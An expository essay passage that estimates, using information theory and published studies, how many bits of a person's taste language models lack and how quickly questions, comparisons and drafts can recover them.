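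*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) is the best-known evidence that a program can judge personality better than friends and family. The program predicted people's scores on a 100-item personality questionnaire from the pages they had liked on Facebook. According to The Stanford Daily's *Researchers find computers are better predictors of personality than friends, family*, it needed 10 Likes to come closer to people's own answers than a colleague did, 70 for a friend or roommate, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. Live Science's *Are Computers Better Judges of Personality Than Friends?* reports that the average user had about 227 Likes.

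This is good evidence that many weak clues add up. But the program's predictions correlated with people's scores at 0.56, so they explained about 31% of the variance. The program also had to predict only the five broad traits the questionnaire measures, whereas a person's taste covers thousands of possible choices. It inferred those traits from Likes, which record many preferences in music, films and much else. Predicting someone's next Like from their five traits would be much harder.

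### Choices that have left no record

A direct record of a preference is far more useful than indirect evidence of it, as the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 showed. For example, if a customer has bought the same lamp three times, a model can suggest it again with some confidence.

A new choice has no such record. Nobody has yet rated a sofa that the model has just designed, and a person who has always rented furnished flats may never have chosen a sofa at all. The model has to infer the new preference from earlier ones, and how much these reveal depends on how strongly the person's tastes are related. Scheibehenne and colleagues cite older studies in which spouses' predictions of each other's attitudes, interests and purchases correlated with the truth at 0.51, but their predictions about new product concepts correlated at only 0.27. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research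 among older adults* reports a similar pattern among surrogates, who were right 79% of the time in scenarios involving the patient's current health but 58% in scenarios involving dementia. Opinions about treatment in dementia may also be more divided, which would make them harder to predict.

Past choices can be a poor guide to preferences when a person's circumstances change, even if the options stay the same. Someone's photographs might show white walls and a small grey sofa because the landlord chose the walls and the sofa was on sale. After they buy a larger flat with a north-facing living room, the photographs are weak evidence of what they want there. Ryan and colleagues describe a similar problem with users' choices between chatbot answers. A user may prefer an answer for its content or its presentation, and the choice alone doesn't show which.

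Collecting more traces would give a model more clues, but it would also expose more private information. In the histories that Zaman and Garimella collected, 34.5% of 1.24 million messages contained personal information. Education and work were the most common subject, followed by lifestyle and habits, and many other messages concerned health, money or religion. A history long enough to reveal someone's taste in furniture is likely to reveal some of this information too. Removing the obvious identifiers gives only partial protection. After Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial anonymiser, GPT-4 still identified 55% of the locations. When a model searches someone's old messages for hints about which lamp they would like, they may have no idea what else it can infer, whereas they would know what they had disclosed if they had answered a question instead.

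## How many bits of one person's taste are missing?

There is no accepted figure for how many bits of a person's taste a language model lacks. The studies described so far report variances, correlations and success rates, and converting these to bits requires assumptions. The total also depends on how many separate factors shape people's tastes and how precisely a model needs to know them, and researchers have settled neither question. The conversions and totals below are therefore estimates, and none appears in the papers that supply the data.

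### Bits in one answer

Suppose many people answer one question, and their departures from the item mean have a variance V. A predictor that accounts for a share R² of that variance leaves (1 − R²)V unexplained. If the answers and predictions follow a normal distribution (the bell curve, also called Gaussian), the predictor supplies

I = −½ log₂(1 − R²) bits.

The formula comes from the entropy of a normal distribution, ½ log₂(2πeV), where V is the variance. The difference between two such entropies depends only on the ratio of their variances, so the units of the answer scale don't matter. A predictor that accounts for three quarters of the variance supplies exactly 1 bit.

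For Twin-2K-500, the shares that Ahn and colleagues measured convert as follows.

| What the predictor uses | Share of the variance in deviations | Bits per answer |
|---|---|---|
| A language model with the person's survey record | 5.28% | 0.04 |
| A regression on the same record | 15.35% | 0.12 |
| The person's own earlier answer to the question | 37.5% | 0.34 |
| The person's private taste, known exactly | 61.2% | 0.68 |

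The last row, 0.68 bits per answer, is the ceiling set by noise. The language model supplied 0.04 of those bits, so about 0.64 were missing. In the Megastudy, 14 demographic facts supplied 0.016 bits per answer and the full record supplied 0.033. The hundreds of answers in the record therefore added only about 0.017 bits per predicted answer to what the demographic facts supplied.

These averages hide large differences between questions. The question-specific variance that the model recovered amounts to 0.10 bits per answer on the ten policy questions and 0.003 bits on the other 29.

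Toubia and colleagues report that people reproduce their own answers with 81.72% accuracy. Accuracy scores like this don't convert into bits, because they are also high when everyone gives the same answers.

An equivalent formula, ½ log₂(1 + private variance/noise variance), gives 0.81 bits per rating for the paintings that Leder and colleagues studied and 0.64 for the faces. These figures exclude differences between people's average ratings. Excluding the corresponding general tendencies from Twin-2K-500 lowers its ceiling from 0.68 to 0.64 bits, the same as for faces. A rating of a painting carries somewhat more information about a person than a typical survey answer does, but still less than 1 bit.

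Survey answers usually come from a short scale, so the normal distribution only roughly approximates them. Suppose a yes-or-no question splits people evenly, and everyone has a settled answer but gives the opposite one 11% of the time. The retest correlation is then about 0.61, as in Twin-2K-500, but each answer carries 0.50 bits about the settled answer instead of the 0.68 bits given by the normal approximation. The bits per answer could therefore be wrong by a quarter or more, although the language model's share would still be small.

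Choices between two chatbot answers need a different conversion. If the two options are equally popular and a model is right with probability p, its prediction supplies 1 − h(p) bits, where h(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. In the tests by Ryan and colleagues on Chatbot Arena, Llama-3.3-70B predicted 56.7% of choices correctly without information about the user and 62.0% with selected past choices. These accuracies correspond to 0.013 and 0.042 bits per choice, so the user's history added about 0.03 bits per choice. This calculation assumes that every prediction was equally likely to be right. If the model's confidence separated more reliable predictions from less reliable ones, the predictions carried more information.

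### Why the bits don't add up

A hundred answers of 0.68 bits each would carry 68 bits only if they concerned unrelated preferences, and many preferences overlap.

A simple model of this overlap describes each person by d numbers, or factors. One factor might be how much they like bare rooms, and another how much they like warm colours. The person's private taste about any particular option is a weighted sum of the factors, and their answer adds noise that is independent from one question to the next. Let s be the variance of private taste divided by the variance of noise. Then n answers, with n at least as large as d, carry at most

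(d/2) log₂(1 + ns/d) bits

about the person.

The bound follows from treating the answers as repeated noisy measurements of the same d factors. The best set of questions covers the factors evenly, so each receives the equivalent of n/d answers. Averaging those answers raises the signal-to-noise ratio from s to ns/d, so each factor yields ½ log₂(1 + ns/d) bits, and the total is d times that. An uneven set of questions yields less, because another measurement reveals less about a factor that has already been measured well.

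In Twin-2K-500, s is 0.612/0.388, or about 1.58. With eight factors, a hundred answers carry at most about 17 bits, a quarter of the 68 you would get by adding up the bits from each answer. The next table shows how the limit changes with the number of factors.

| Number of factors | 10 answers | 100 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 bits | 3.7 bits | 5.3 bits |
| 8 | 6.3 bits | 17 bits | 31 bits |
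| 30 | 6.8 bits | 40 bits | 86 bits |
| 100 | 6.8 bits | 68 bits | 203 bits |
| Every answer unrelated | 6.8 bits | 68 bits | 683 bits |

When there are fewer answers than factors, the limit is 0.68 bits times the number of answers. Ten answers carry nearly as much information with eight factors as with a hundred. A thousand answers carry more than six times as much with a hundred factors as with eight, so any estimate of the information in someone's whole taste depends mainly on d, the number of factors.

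### How many factors are there?

Researchers who personalise language models often assume that few bits of a person's taste are missing. They use reward models, which score responses by how much people would like them. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write each user's scores as a weighted sum of base functions that all users share, so they need to estimate only the weights for a new user. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) likewise places each user's preferences on a low-dimensional surface inside a larger space. Both papers assume this structure, so neither is evidence for it.

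*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reported results that seemed to support the assumption. Its system learns a set of shared reward functions and gives each user a weight for each one. The paper selected the number of functions by testing values between 2 and 50 on held-out data, but doesn't report the values selected. On PRISM, the system saw fewer than four comparisons on average from each new user and then predicted 71.0% of that user's other choices, compared with 61.0% for a single reward function shared by everyone. Four choices between two options carry at most 4 bits, so this would have meant that very little information about a person can improve predictions substantially.

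The result has not held up. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found that the code released by Bose and colleagues stored the preferred response as ordinary text and the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the preferred response by its punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues ran the method on corrected data, its accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model without personalisation. They also report that, according to private correspondence with the developers, the fault affected the published figures.

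Eldagla and colleagues then built their own version, which splits each user's weights into a part shared by the population and a personal part. They tested it on 200 users from Community Alignment, the collection of 15,000 people's choices described earlier. The median user had made 225 comparisons. The shared part predicted new choices about 3 percentage points more accurately than the original reward model. Removing the personal parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, and the personal parts didn't improve accuracy even for users with more than 250 comparisons.

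The method can detect personal tastes when they are strong and simple. With simulated users who had opposing tastes, a user's own weights predicted their choices 40 percentage points better than another user's weights did. When the researchers added an artificial disagreement to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They caution that real preferences could be weaker or take a form that the method can't represent. It uses only weighted sums of one reward model's internal features, so it might miss a preference for a certain kind of humour. The study therefore removes one piece of evidence that the number of factors is small, but it doesn't show that the number is large.

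LoRe also did well on simulated users, predicting 94% to 96% of their choices. But those users came from *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025), which made each one a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, so their preferences were low-dimensional by construction. In the most varied population that Bose and colleagues tested, each user closely followed one of the ten models. If the ten were equally common, identifying a user's model would take log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

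Even so, the simulated users disagreed a great deal. Zollo and colleagues gave them eight responses to each request, and for about 60% of requests, at least five of the eight were somebody's favourite. People can therefore disagree widely even when their preferences depend on only a few factors, so we can't infer the number of factors from how much they disagree.

### Typical and untypical taste

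One study seems to find a single factor in people's taste for ordinary sights and sounds. In *"Taste typicality" is a foundational and multi-modal dimension of ordinary aesthetic experience* (2022), Chen, Chang and colleagues had 200 people rate 88 photographs and 88 sounds, such as typing or boiling water, from 1 to 6. They measured each person's "taste typicality", the correlation between that person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. People with typical taste in photographs also tended to have typical taste in sounds, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.33 in two experiments.

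The researchers then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset. The first pattern explained 34% to 46% of the variance, and the second explained at most 7.5%. For photographs and sounds taken separately, the first pattern matched typicality almost perfectly. They conclude that people's tastes differ mainly in how typical they are.

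But their analysis left the item means in the data, so its first pattern mostly reflects what people agree about, which a model can already have in its prior. The published figures can be used to separate this agreement from differences between people. In the first experiment, typicality for photographs averaged 0.664, with a standard deviation of 0.107. The squares of these two numbers add up to 0.45, close to the 46% of variance that the first pattern explained. Only 0.107², about 1% of the total variance, comes from differences between people in how typical they are. The same calculation gives between 1% and 2% for the other photographs and sounds. Knowing that someone has typical taste would help a model decide how far to rely on the item means, but it would help very little in predicting which photographs that person likes more than other people do.

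The study instead suggests a rough minimum for the number of factors in private taste. People rated some of the photographs again at the end of the session, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.86. If 86% of the variance was stable and 46% was shared, about 40% was private taste. No later pattern accounted for more than 4.9% of the variance, so it would take at least eight equal factors to make up that 40%, and more if they were unequal. The minimum is uncertain because Chen and colleagues retested people within the same session and excluded those who were very inconsistent. If only 70% of the variance were stable over a longer period, the minimum would fall to about five.

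Starr (2023) notes in *Aesthetic experience models human learning* that factor analyses in other studies of aesthetic judgment differ in how many components they need, with some needing ten or more. Starr also describes a model of responses to paintings that adds up 13 features, from brightness contrast to whether the picture seems "hot" or "cold". If people differed only in how much weight they gave each feature, their tastes would have at most 13 factors. But the model predicted average ratings only moderately well, so people probably respond to other features too.

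### Opinions that don't follow from other opinions

The large question-specific part in Twin-2K-500 doesn't by itself show that there are a great many factors. In a survey where half of the statements are left-wing and half are right-wing, a left-wing person would agree with the first half and reject the second, so their average answer would be unremarkable. Ahn and colleagues' method would count this pattern as entirely question-specific, even though a single factor produced it.

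*Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) tries to separate such factors from opinions specific to one issue, using Americans' views on prominent issues. One ideological dimension accounted for about one seventh of the variation, while idiosyncratic preferences and unstable answers accounted for about three sevenths each. Adding a second dimension doubled ideology's share. By the formula for normal distributions, one dimension gives 0.11 bits of information about each answer and two give 0.24, out of 0.61 for all stable opinion.

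The remaining idiosyncratic part of a person's opinions matters more over a long series of questions. This estimate assumes that it accounts for two sevenths of the variation once both ideological dimensions are known. Over a hundred questions, the two dimensions can contribute only about 4 bits, because later answers mostly repeat information from the earlier ones. The idiosyncratic opinions add another 37 bits if each is peculiar to its own issue, but at most 15 bits if they follow from ten further factors.

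Evidence from Britain suggests that the number of missing bits is fairly high. In *Idiosyncratic issue opinion and political choice*, Vivyan, Lauderdale and Hanretty (2025) analysed surveys that followed the same people over time. They found that people often hold meaningful opinions in combinations that don't follow any ideology, and they describe electoral politics as highly multidimensional.

The regression on Twin-2K-500 predicted 15.35% of the variance, a quarter of the 61.2% that is stable. This is also evidence against the idea that a handful of factors explains people's answers. If eight factors lay behind all of the roughly 500 questions, and every answer had the same ratio of private taste to noise, the factor model implies that 500 answers would leave only about 1% of the variance in each factor unknown. A regression on a person's record could then predict nearly all of the stable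 variance.

Some of that shortfall arises because the regression had to learn its weights from about 1,600 other people, and because many items in the record were tests of reasoning or facts about the person's background. But the gap is large, which suggests either that the answers depend on many factors or that the target questions depend on factors the rest of the survey hardly covers. Either would limit a model that has only the record in much the same way.

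Eight factors therefore look more like a minimum than a best guess, even within one domain. No study gives a convincing maximum. The totals below use 8, 30 and 100 factors to show the range.

### How the total depends on precision

Factors vary continuously, so, as with the lightness of a wall, the number of bits depends on the precision. Rate-distortion theory, another part of Shannon's work, gives the smallest number of bits that can describe a quantity to within a chosen average error. For a normally distributed factor, it is

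log₂(σ/ε) bits,

where σ is the factor's standard deviation among people and ε is the typical error that one is willing to accept (the square root of the average squared error). With d independent factors of equal size, the total is d times as large. Halving the typical error costs one more bit per factor.

The same formula gives the minimum information about the factors that a predictor requires to reach a given accuracy. Predicting a share q of the variance in private taste requires at least (d/2) log₂[1/(1 − q)] bits. The first three rows of the table apply this to the results from Twin-2K-500.

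| Level of accuracy | Share of private taste predicted | 8 factors | 30 factors | 100 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The language model with the full record | 9% | 0.5 bits | 2 bits | 7 bits |
| The regression on the same record | 25% | 1.7 bits | 6 bits | 21 bits |
| The person's own earlier answers | 61% | 5.5 bits | 20 bits | 68 bits |
| Typical error half of the spread among people | 75% | 8 bits | 30 bits | 100 bits |
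| Typical error a quarter of the spread | 94% | 16 bits | 60 bits | 200 bits |
| Typical error an eighth of the spread | 98% | 24 bits | 90 bits | 300 bits |

For 30 factors, a model needs about 60 bits to bring its typical error down to a quarter of the spread among people. The language model's predictions show that it had at least 2 of those bits. It may have had more, because the formula assumes the errors are spread evenly across factors, and a model can have a lot of information about one factor and little about the rest. Even so, most of the 60 bits were probably missing.

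Greater precision soon adds little, because people's own answers are noisy. Suppose a model predicts new answers to questions like those in Twin-2K-500. With a typical error of a quarter of the spread, it would account for about 57% of the variance in deviations. With an error of an eighth it would account for 60%, and with no error 61.2%. If there are 30 factors, going from a quarter to an eighth takes 30 more bits and gains 3 percentage points. A quarter is therefore a reasonable target, which puts the total between 16 bits for 8 factors and 200 bits for 100.

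The total is smaller when some factors vary much less than others. Suppose the standard deviation across people is 4 points for how bare they like a room, 2 points for how warm they like the light, and 1 point for how glossy they like the furniture, all measured by the effect on how much a person likes the room. If a typical error of 1 point on each is acceptable, the first factor takes 2 bits and the second takes 1. The third takes none, because guessing the average already gives a typical error of 1 point. The total is 3 bits, whereas three factors that each had a standard deviation of 4 points would take 6. A domain can therefore have dozens of factors and still need few bits if most of them hardly affect what people like.

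### A catalogue of everybody

A different argument limits the total without any assumption about factors. If a model's prior contained a full description of every living person's taste, with the names removed, the model would have to choose among a little over eight billion descriptions to find the one for the person asking. Since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, 33 error-free bits would be enough. The description would then supply everything else about the person's taste, however many bits that took to describe.

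This limit matters only if tastes are complicated. With 8 factors and a typical error of a quarter of the spread, 16 bits distinguish about 65,000 tastes. Each taste would belong to more than 100,000 people on average, so a list of individuals would add nothing useful to the population distribution. With 30 factors, possible tastes would far outnumber people, and the list would be very valuable.

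In the earlier example, a room with thirty unrelated choices among four options takes 60 bits to specify. If every living person preferred a different room, their rooms would make up only about one in 140 million of the 4³⁰ possible rooms. A model with a list of those rooms would need 33 bits instead of 60 to identify one person's room. The list would save 27 bits by ruling out combinations of preferences that no living person has.

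Most people have written down at most a small part of their taste, so no corpus contains the rest. Population statistics show which combinations of preferences are likely, but not which one a particular person has, and a more capable model can't supply the missing preferences.

Even a complete list would go out of date as people's tastes changed, and it would cover new designs only if its entries were general enough to predict people's reactions to them. The 33 bits would also have to be free of error, but a typical survey answer provides at most 0.68 bits and sometimes points to the wrong entry.

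## How quickly do questions close the gap?

A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, and it carries that much only if yes and no were equally likely and the person never answers wrongly. People do answer wrongly, because they misread a question, hurry or happen to be in an odd mood. If they give the opposite of their settled preference with probability e, one answer can carry at most

1 − h(e) bits,

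where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. The answer itself has up to 1 bit of entropy, but h(e) of that only reflects whether the person slipped. The next table shows the smallest number of such answers that could supply 10 bits, or the 60 bits estimated earlier for 30 factors.

| Chance of a wrong answer | Most bits per answer | Answers for 10 bits | Answers for 60 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
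| 0% | 1 | 10 | 60 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 19 | 113 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 36 | 216 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 85 | 506 |

A real series of questions takes longer, because some questions overlap and others split people unevenly. Repeating a question is an inefficient way to correct errors. At a 20% error rate, answers to three well-chosen questions can provide up to 0.83 bits in total, but three independent answers to the same question provide only 0.59. People also remember what they said, so they may repeat the mistake.

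The error rate depends on the question as well as the person. Someone choosing between cream and ivory walls may answer almost at random. They would pick cream over black every time, but so would nearly everyone else, so the model would learn little from asking. The most useful questions are ones that people disagree on but are each sure about.

### Choosing the next question

Expected information gain combines these two requirements in one number. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, use it to choose a language model's questions. For a question with answer Y about a taste T, it is the mutual information between the two, which can be written in two ways:

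H(T) − H(T | Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | T).

The right side is often easier to calculate. It is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if we already knew the person's taste.

Suppose a client is equally likely to prefer any of four styles: bare, panelled, cluttered or rustic. The model can ask one of two questions.

- "Is bare your favourite?" The client always answers this correctly. A quarter of clients say yes, so H(Y) = h(0.25) = 0.81 bits. Someone who knew the taste would know the answer, so nothing is subtracted and the gain is 0.81 bits.
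- "Do you like to keep your things out of sight?" Of those who prefer bare or panelled rooms, 90% say yes, and of the others, 10% do. Half of all clients say yes, so H(Y) = 1 bit. But h(0.1) = 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain even if the taste were known, so the gain is only 0.53 bits.

The model should ask about the bare style, although the other question splits clients more evenly. A rule based only on even splits would pick the wrong question here, and it can also pick irrelevant ones. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of asking about ice cream to recommend films. The answer is hard to predict, but it doesn't help the model choose films.

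A question that reduces uncertainty about taste doesn't necessarily improve the decision at hand. If the landlord forbids painting, a question about wall colour could yield a full bit without changing the design. Even when every question is relevant, the one that yields more information may not lead to a better proposal. An error-free question that separated bare and panelled from cluttered and rustic would yield 1 bit, compared with 0.81 for the question about the bare style. But if the model has to propose a room straight afterwards, it will be right half the time with either question. After the even split, it guesses between two styles. After the question about the bare style, it is certain for a quarter of clients and guesses among three styles for the rest, which makes it right for another quarter of all clients. The even split is better only if the model can ask again, since one more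 question then always identifies the style.

### Ranking many things from few comparisons

A model can also ask people to choose between pairs of options, and the number of comparisons it needs depends heavily on how their tastes are organised. Ranking 100 sofas by preference takes at least 525 comparisons if every order is equally likely, because there are 100! possible orders and log₂ 100! is about 525. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) shows how much this number falls when preferences have a simple structure.

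They assume that each object has a known position in a space of d dimensions, and that each person has an ideal point in the same space and prefers whatever lies closer to it. For sofas, the dimensions might be softness and size. Each comparison between two objects then shows on which side of a dividing line (a plane, in higher dimensions) the person's ideal point lies. All the dividing lines together cut the space into cells, and every point in a cell gives the same ranking. The number of cells for n objects, Q(n, d), follows the rule

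Q(n, d) = Q(n − 1, d) + (n − 1) Q(n − 1, d − 1),

with Q(1, d) = Q(n, 0) = 1. For large n it grows like n²ᵈ, so about 2d log₂ n bits specify a ranking. For 100 sofas and two dimensions, the rule gives about 12 million rankings, so at least 24 comparisons are needed. With eight dimensions the minimum is a little over 80. (These two figures are calculated from the rule and are not in the paper.)

Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm comes close to this minimum on average. It adds objects one at a time and skips any comparison whose result already follows from earlier answers. Once the cell that contains the ideal point is small, few of the remaining lines cross it, so most comparisons need no question. Jamieson and Nowak liken this to an optician, who can find the right lens among millions of prescriptions with a handful of "better or worse?" questions.

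Choosing pairs at random is far less efficient. Their formula implies that a random selection would need at least 3,500 of the 4,950 possible pairs to have an even chance of determining the exact ranking of 100 sofas in two dimensions. It needs so many because an exact ranking includes the order of near ties, which only a few of the comparisons can settle. A designer rarely needs to know whether a sofa is 61st or 62nd, so random questions should be much less wasteful in practice.

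The result also assumes that people's answers never contradict their ranking and that the model knows where every object lies. When some answers are persistently wrong, another version of Jamieson and Nowak's method finds an approximately correct ranking with a number of comparisons proportional to d log² n.

### Choices, ratings, open answers and drafts

Questions with more possible answers can reveal more. Picking one of five designs can carry up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and a rating on a seven-point scale up to about 2.8 bits. Noise removes much of this information. By the earlier estimate, a rating of an abstract painting in the study by Leder and colleagues carried only about 0.8 bits about the person's private taste.

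An open question has no fixed list of answers, so a single reply can carry many bits. Suppose a client could have any one of 500 equally likely complaints about their living room. If they name it, the model gains about 9 bits. Getting the same information from yes-or-no questions would take about nine answers if each question halved the list, and about 250 on average if the model went through the complaints one by one. An open answer can also mention something that wasn't on the model's list.

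The length of a reply, like the length of a prompt, is a poor measure of how much it reveals. People may also be unable to answer an open question, like the essay writer who asked for a unique tone but couldn't say which kind. Open answers are also hard to plan for, so Choudhury and colleagues restrict their system to multiple-choice questions. A model can easily assign probabilities to five answer letters, but its uncertainty over free text is much harder to measure.

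Showing people a draft gives them something to react to and lets them choose what to mention. Tsaknakis and colleagues tested this with simulated users who each had three hidden preferences about how a model should summarise a text. In the standard version, users only answered the model's questions. In a second version, the model also showed a draft summary at every turn, and users could comment on it instead of answering.

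| Text and model | Success when users only answer | Success when users may also criticise |
|---|---|---|
| News, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 78% | 98% |
| News, GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 100% |
| Wikipedia, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67% | 80% |
| Wikipedia, GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 98% |
| Patents, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 80% | 96% |
| Patents, GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 100% |

Criticism didn't consistently make the conversations shorter, but it made far more of them succeed. The simulated users had their preferences written out for them, so they could always see what was wrong with a draft and say so. Tsaknakis and colleagues doubt that real users would stay so engaged or know their own preferences so well. But real users who can't describe a preference in advance may still recognise a draft that violates it, and this test couldn't measure that advantage of criticism because every preference was already in words.

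### How well models ask when left to themselves

Models often ask too few questions. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on problems in areas such as mathematics, science and social reasoning. The simulated users wanted different kinds of explanation, such as plain language or technical detail, but said so only when asked. The models could ask up to five questions but asked 1.42 on average. In 29.0% of cases, their personalised response fitted the user's preferences less well than a generic one. When the researchers fixed the conversation's length instead, the fit levelled off after three to five turns.

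An earlier version of *PrefDisco* tested 22 models and reports that they tended not to ask questions, even though asking improved the fit. In that version, 42.6% of model-task combinations did worse with personalisation than without. This percentage and the later version's measure different things, so they don't show that models improved between versions.

A language model decided which preferences in the benchmark were relevant to each task. In a check on 20 scenarios, its labels matched the majority view of three human annotators only 61.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The benchmark may therefore reward some questions about things that real users wouldn't care about.

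Tsaknakis and colleagues found that how well models satisfied users' hidden preferences depended mostly on the topic. They tested four small models, which could ask up to ten questions before answering a request. When users had three hidden preferences, all four models satisfied them in around 90% of medical conversations but in only 20% to 50% of shopping conversations. Across the whole benchmark, success ranged from 32% to 98%. Successful conversations were usually short, so models tended to find the preferences early or not at all.

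Poor questions caused only some of the failures. The most common errors were forgetting or contradicting a preference the user had already stated, and applying one only partly. More questions wouldn't fix these errors, but a more capable model probably would.

The order of questions matters too. In the Mumbai restaurant example, the slower model left the general question about diet until last. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to start with general questions. The method deletes one piece of information at a time from profiles of film tastes, from the most specific to the most general. At each step, a larger model writes the question that would recover the deleted piece. Gemma 7B, a small open model, then trains on these steps in reverse, so it learns to ask about genres before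 directors. The paper reports better recovery of the profiles, again with simulated users.

### Methods that plan their questions

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, the paper with the tennis-playing reader, introduced GATE, an early system in which a language model questioned people about their preferences in reading, moral judgements and rules for email addresses. The answers were often more informative than instructions or labelled examples from the same people. GATE let the language model choose the questions. OPEN, which Handa and colleagues introduced in 2024, added an explicit calculation. As Choudhury and colleagues describe it, a language model proposes the features that might matter, and a separate statistical model tracks how much the person values each one.

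BED-LLM, the method of Choudhury and colleagues, needs no separate model of this kind. At each turn, the language model lists possible answers to the problem and discards those that conflict with what the user has said. It then proposes several questions and estimates how a user would reply to them if each remaining answer were correct. The program uses these estimates to calculate each question's expected information gain and asks the question with the highest.

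The first test of BED-LLM was Twenty Questions, with a language model answering the questions. The table shows how often GPT-4o had the right answer at the end of the game.

| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| It simply wrote the next question | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| It reasoned before writing the question | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| It picked the most informative candidate by its own judgement | 70% | 50% | 42% |
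| The program picked the most even split | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| The program calculated the expected information gain (BED-LLM) | 93% | 86% | 64% |

Twenty answers are more than enough for this game, so GPT-4o's failures without BED-LLM came from how it used its questions. BED-LLM depended on discarding candidates that the answers had ruled out, and without that step it identified only 25% of the animals. In one game, GPT-4o-mini still suggested Angela Davis and Rosa Parks after an answer had shown that the person was male.

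BED-LLM's advantage over a model without it was smaller for film tastes than in Twenty Questions. Choudhury and colleagues had a language model turn the ratings of 200 real film viewers into written profiles, and another model answered questions as each viewer. After up to five multiple-choice questions, the questioner recommended ten films, and the answering model rated how well they fitted the profile. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those of a model that wrote its own questions, most clearly when the questioner and the answerer came from different model families. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer brought no improvement.

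CAPE relies much more on knowledge of the population. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple statistical model on complete profiles of simulated users from PrefDisco to learn which preferences go together. For a new user, the model asks about one preference at a time, updates its estimates of all the others, and passes the predicted profile to GPT-4.1, which writes the response. The scores run from 0% for a response with no information about preferences to 100% for one based on the user's true profile. The last column is calculated from the other two.

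| Tasks | Population average, no questions | CAPE, five questions | Share of the remaining gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 73.2% | 77.4% | 16% |
| Mathematics | 74.3% | 80.1% | 23% |
| Social reasoning | 82.1% | 87.3% | 29% |
| Common sense | 72.4% | 78.2% | 21% |

Using the population average achieved most of the possible improvement without any questions. Five questions then closed about a fifth of the remaining gap. GPT-4.1, which received no population data and asked its own five questions, achieved only 18% to 31% of the possible improvement. That was worse than using the population average and asking nothing, mainly because the model used neutral defaults for preferences its questions hadn't covered.

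Careful selection of questions added little. In the overall comparison, random questions closed 21% of the gap, while CAPE's choices closed 24% and saved about one question per user. The ability to infer other preferences from each answer mattered more. When the researchers removed the learned correlations, the results stayed close to the population average however many questions CAPE asked. The small benefit of selection fits the ranking result, since most random questions are wasted only when every near tie has to be settled.

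Each simulated user cared about only two to four of the 15 preferences that CAPE could ask about. If a user cares about three, there are 455 possible sets of three, so it takes 8.8 bits just to identify which ones matter. Five questions chosen at random would cover one of those three on average. (Neither calculation is in the paper.) An open question such as "What matters most to you?" might identify all three at once, but CAPE doesn't ask open questions. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real users would be noisier and less consistent than simulated ones. Simulated users may also be too similar to one another, which would make the population average look better than it should.

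### Real people's answers

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) uses the answers that 5,652 real people in Britain and the United States gave to the World Values Survey, which covers religion, politics, science and other subjects. It reduces almost every question to a choice between two statements. For each of 848 people held out of training, it can reveal answers one at a time from a pool of 131 questions, and then has to predict the answers to eight others. It picks the question whose answer should be most informative about those eight, and stops when the best remaining question is expected to add too little information compared with the first.

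| Answers revealed | Share of the gain from the person's full record |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43.5% |
| 2 | 70.1% |
| 8.1 on average (VISTA's own stopping point) | 93.5% |

On a survey of 858 Americans' opinions and general beliefs about the world, VISTA stopped after about a quarter of the 33 available questions and kept 62.5% of the gain. Continuing to ten questions brought no significant improvement. A standard method from educational testing, which places each person on a single scale, kept at most 42% of the gain at its own stopping point.

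In the World Values Survey test, even the full record seems to have improved accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, an estimate based on VISTA's lead of 1.65 points over the educational method. These results are therefore weak evidence that people's values contain very little information, even though eight answers to two-sided questions carry at most 8 bits. In a separate test with people's complete records, VISTA's statistical component predicted 78.9% of other answers correctly, compared with 72.7% for an average profile. When it had to work through a language model, the figures were 64.9% and 63.3%, so most of the advantage was lost.

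A few questions therefore captured nearly everything this method could infer about one answer from the others. They didn't capture opinions specific to a single issue, which made up a large part of the stable variation in the surveys discussed earlier. Once the curve is flat, further questions of the same kind no longer help, but much of the person's taste may still be unknown. To learn an opinion that doesn't follow from any other, a model has to ask about it directly.

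### Two hours of open questions

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of open questions with real people. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 Americans about their lives and views. A language model given the transcript then predicted that person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion. The model matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later.

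The 85% is the rate at which the model matched people's answers (about 69%) divided by the rate at which people matched their own when asked again (about 81%). With only demographic facts, the ratio was 71%, so the interviews clearly supplied useful information. But the ratio also counts matches on answers that almost everybody shares, as does the similar score on which the item mean beat the digital twins in Twin-2K-500. The 85% therefore doesn't mean that two hours of conversation captured 85% of what distinguishes one person from another.

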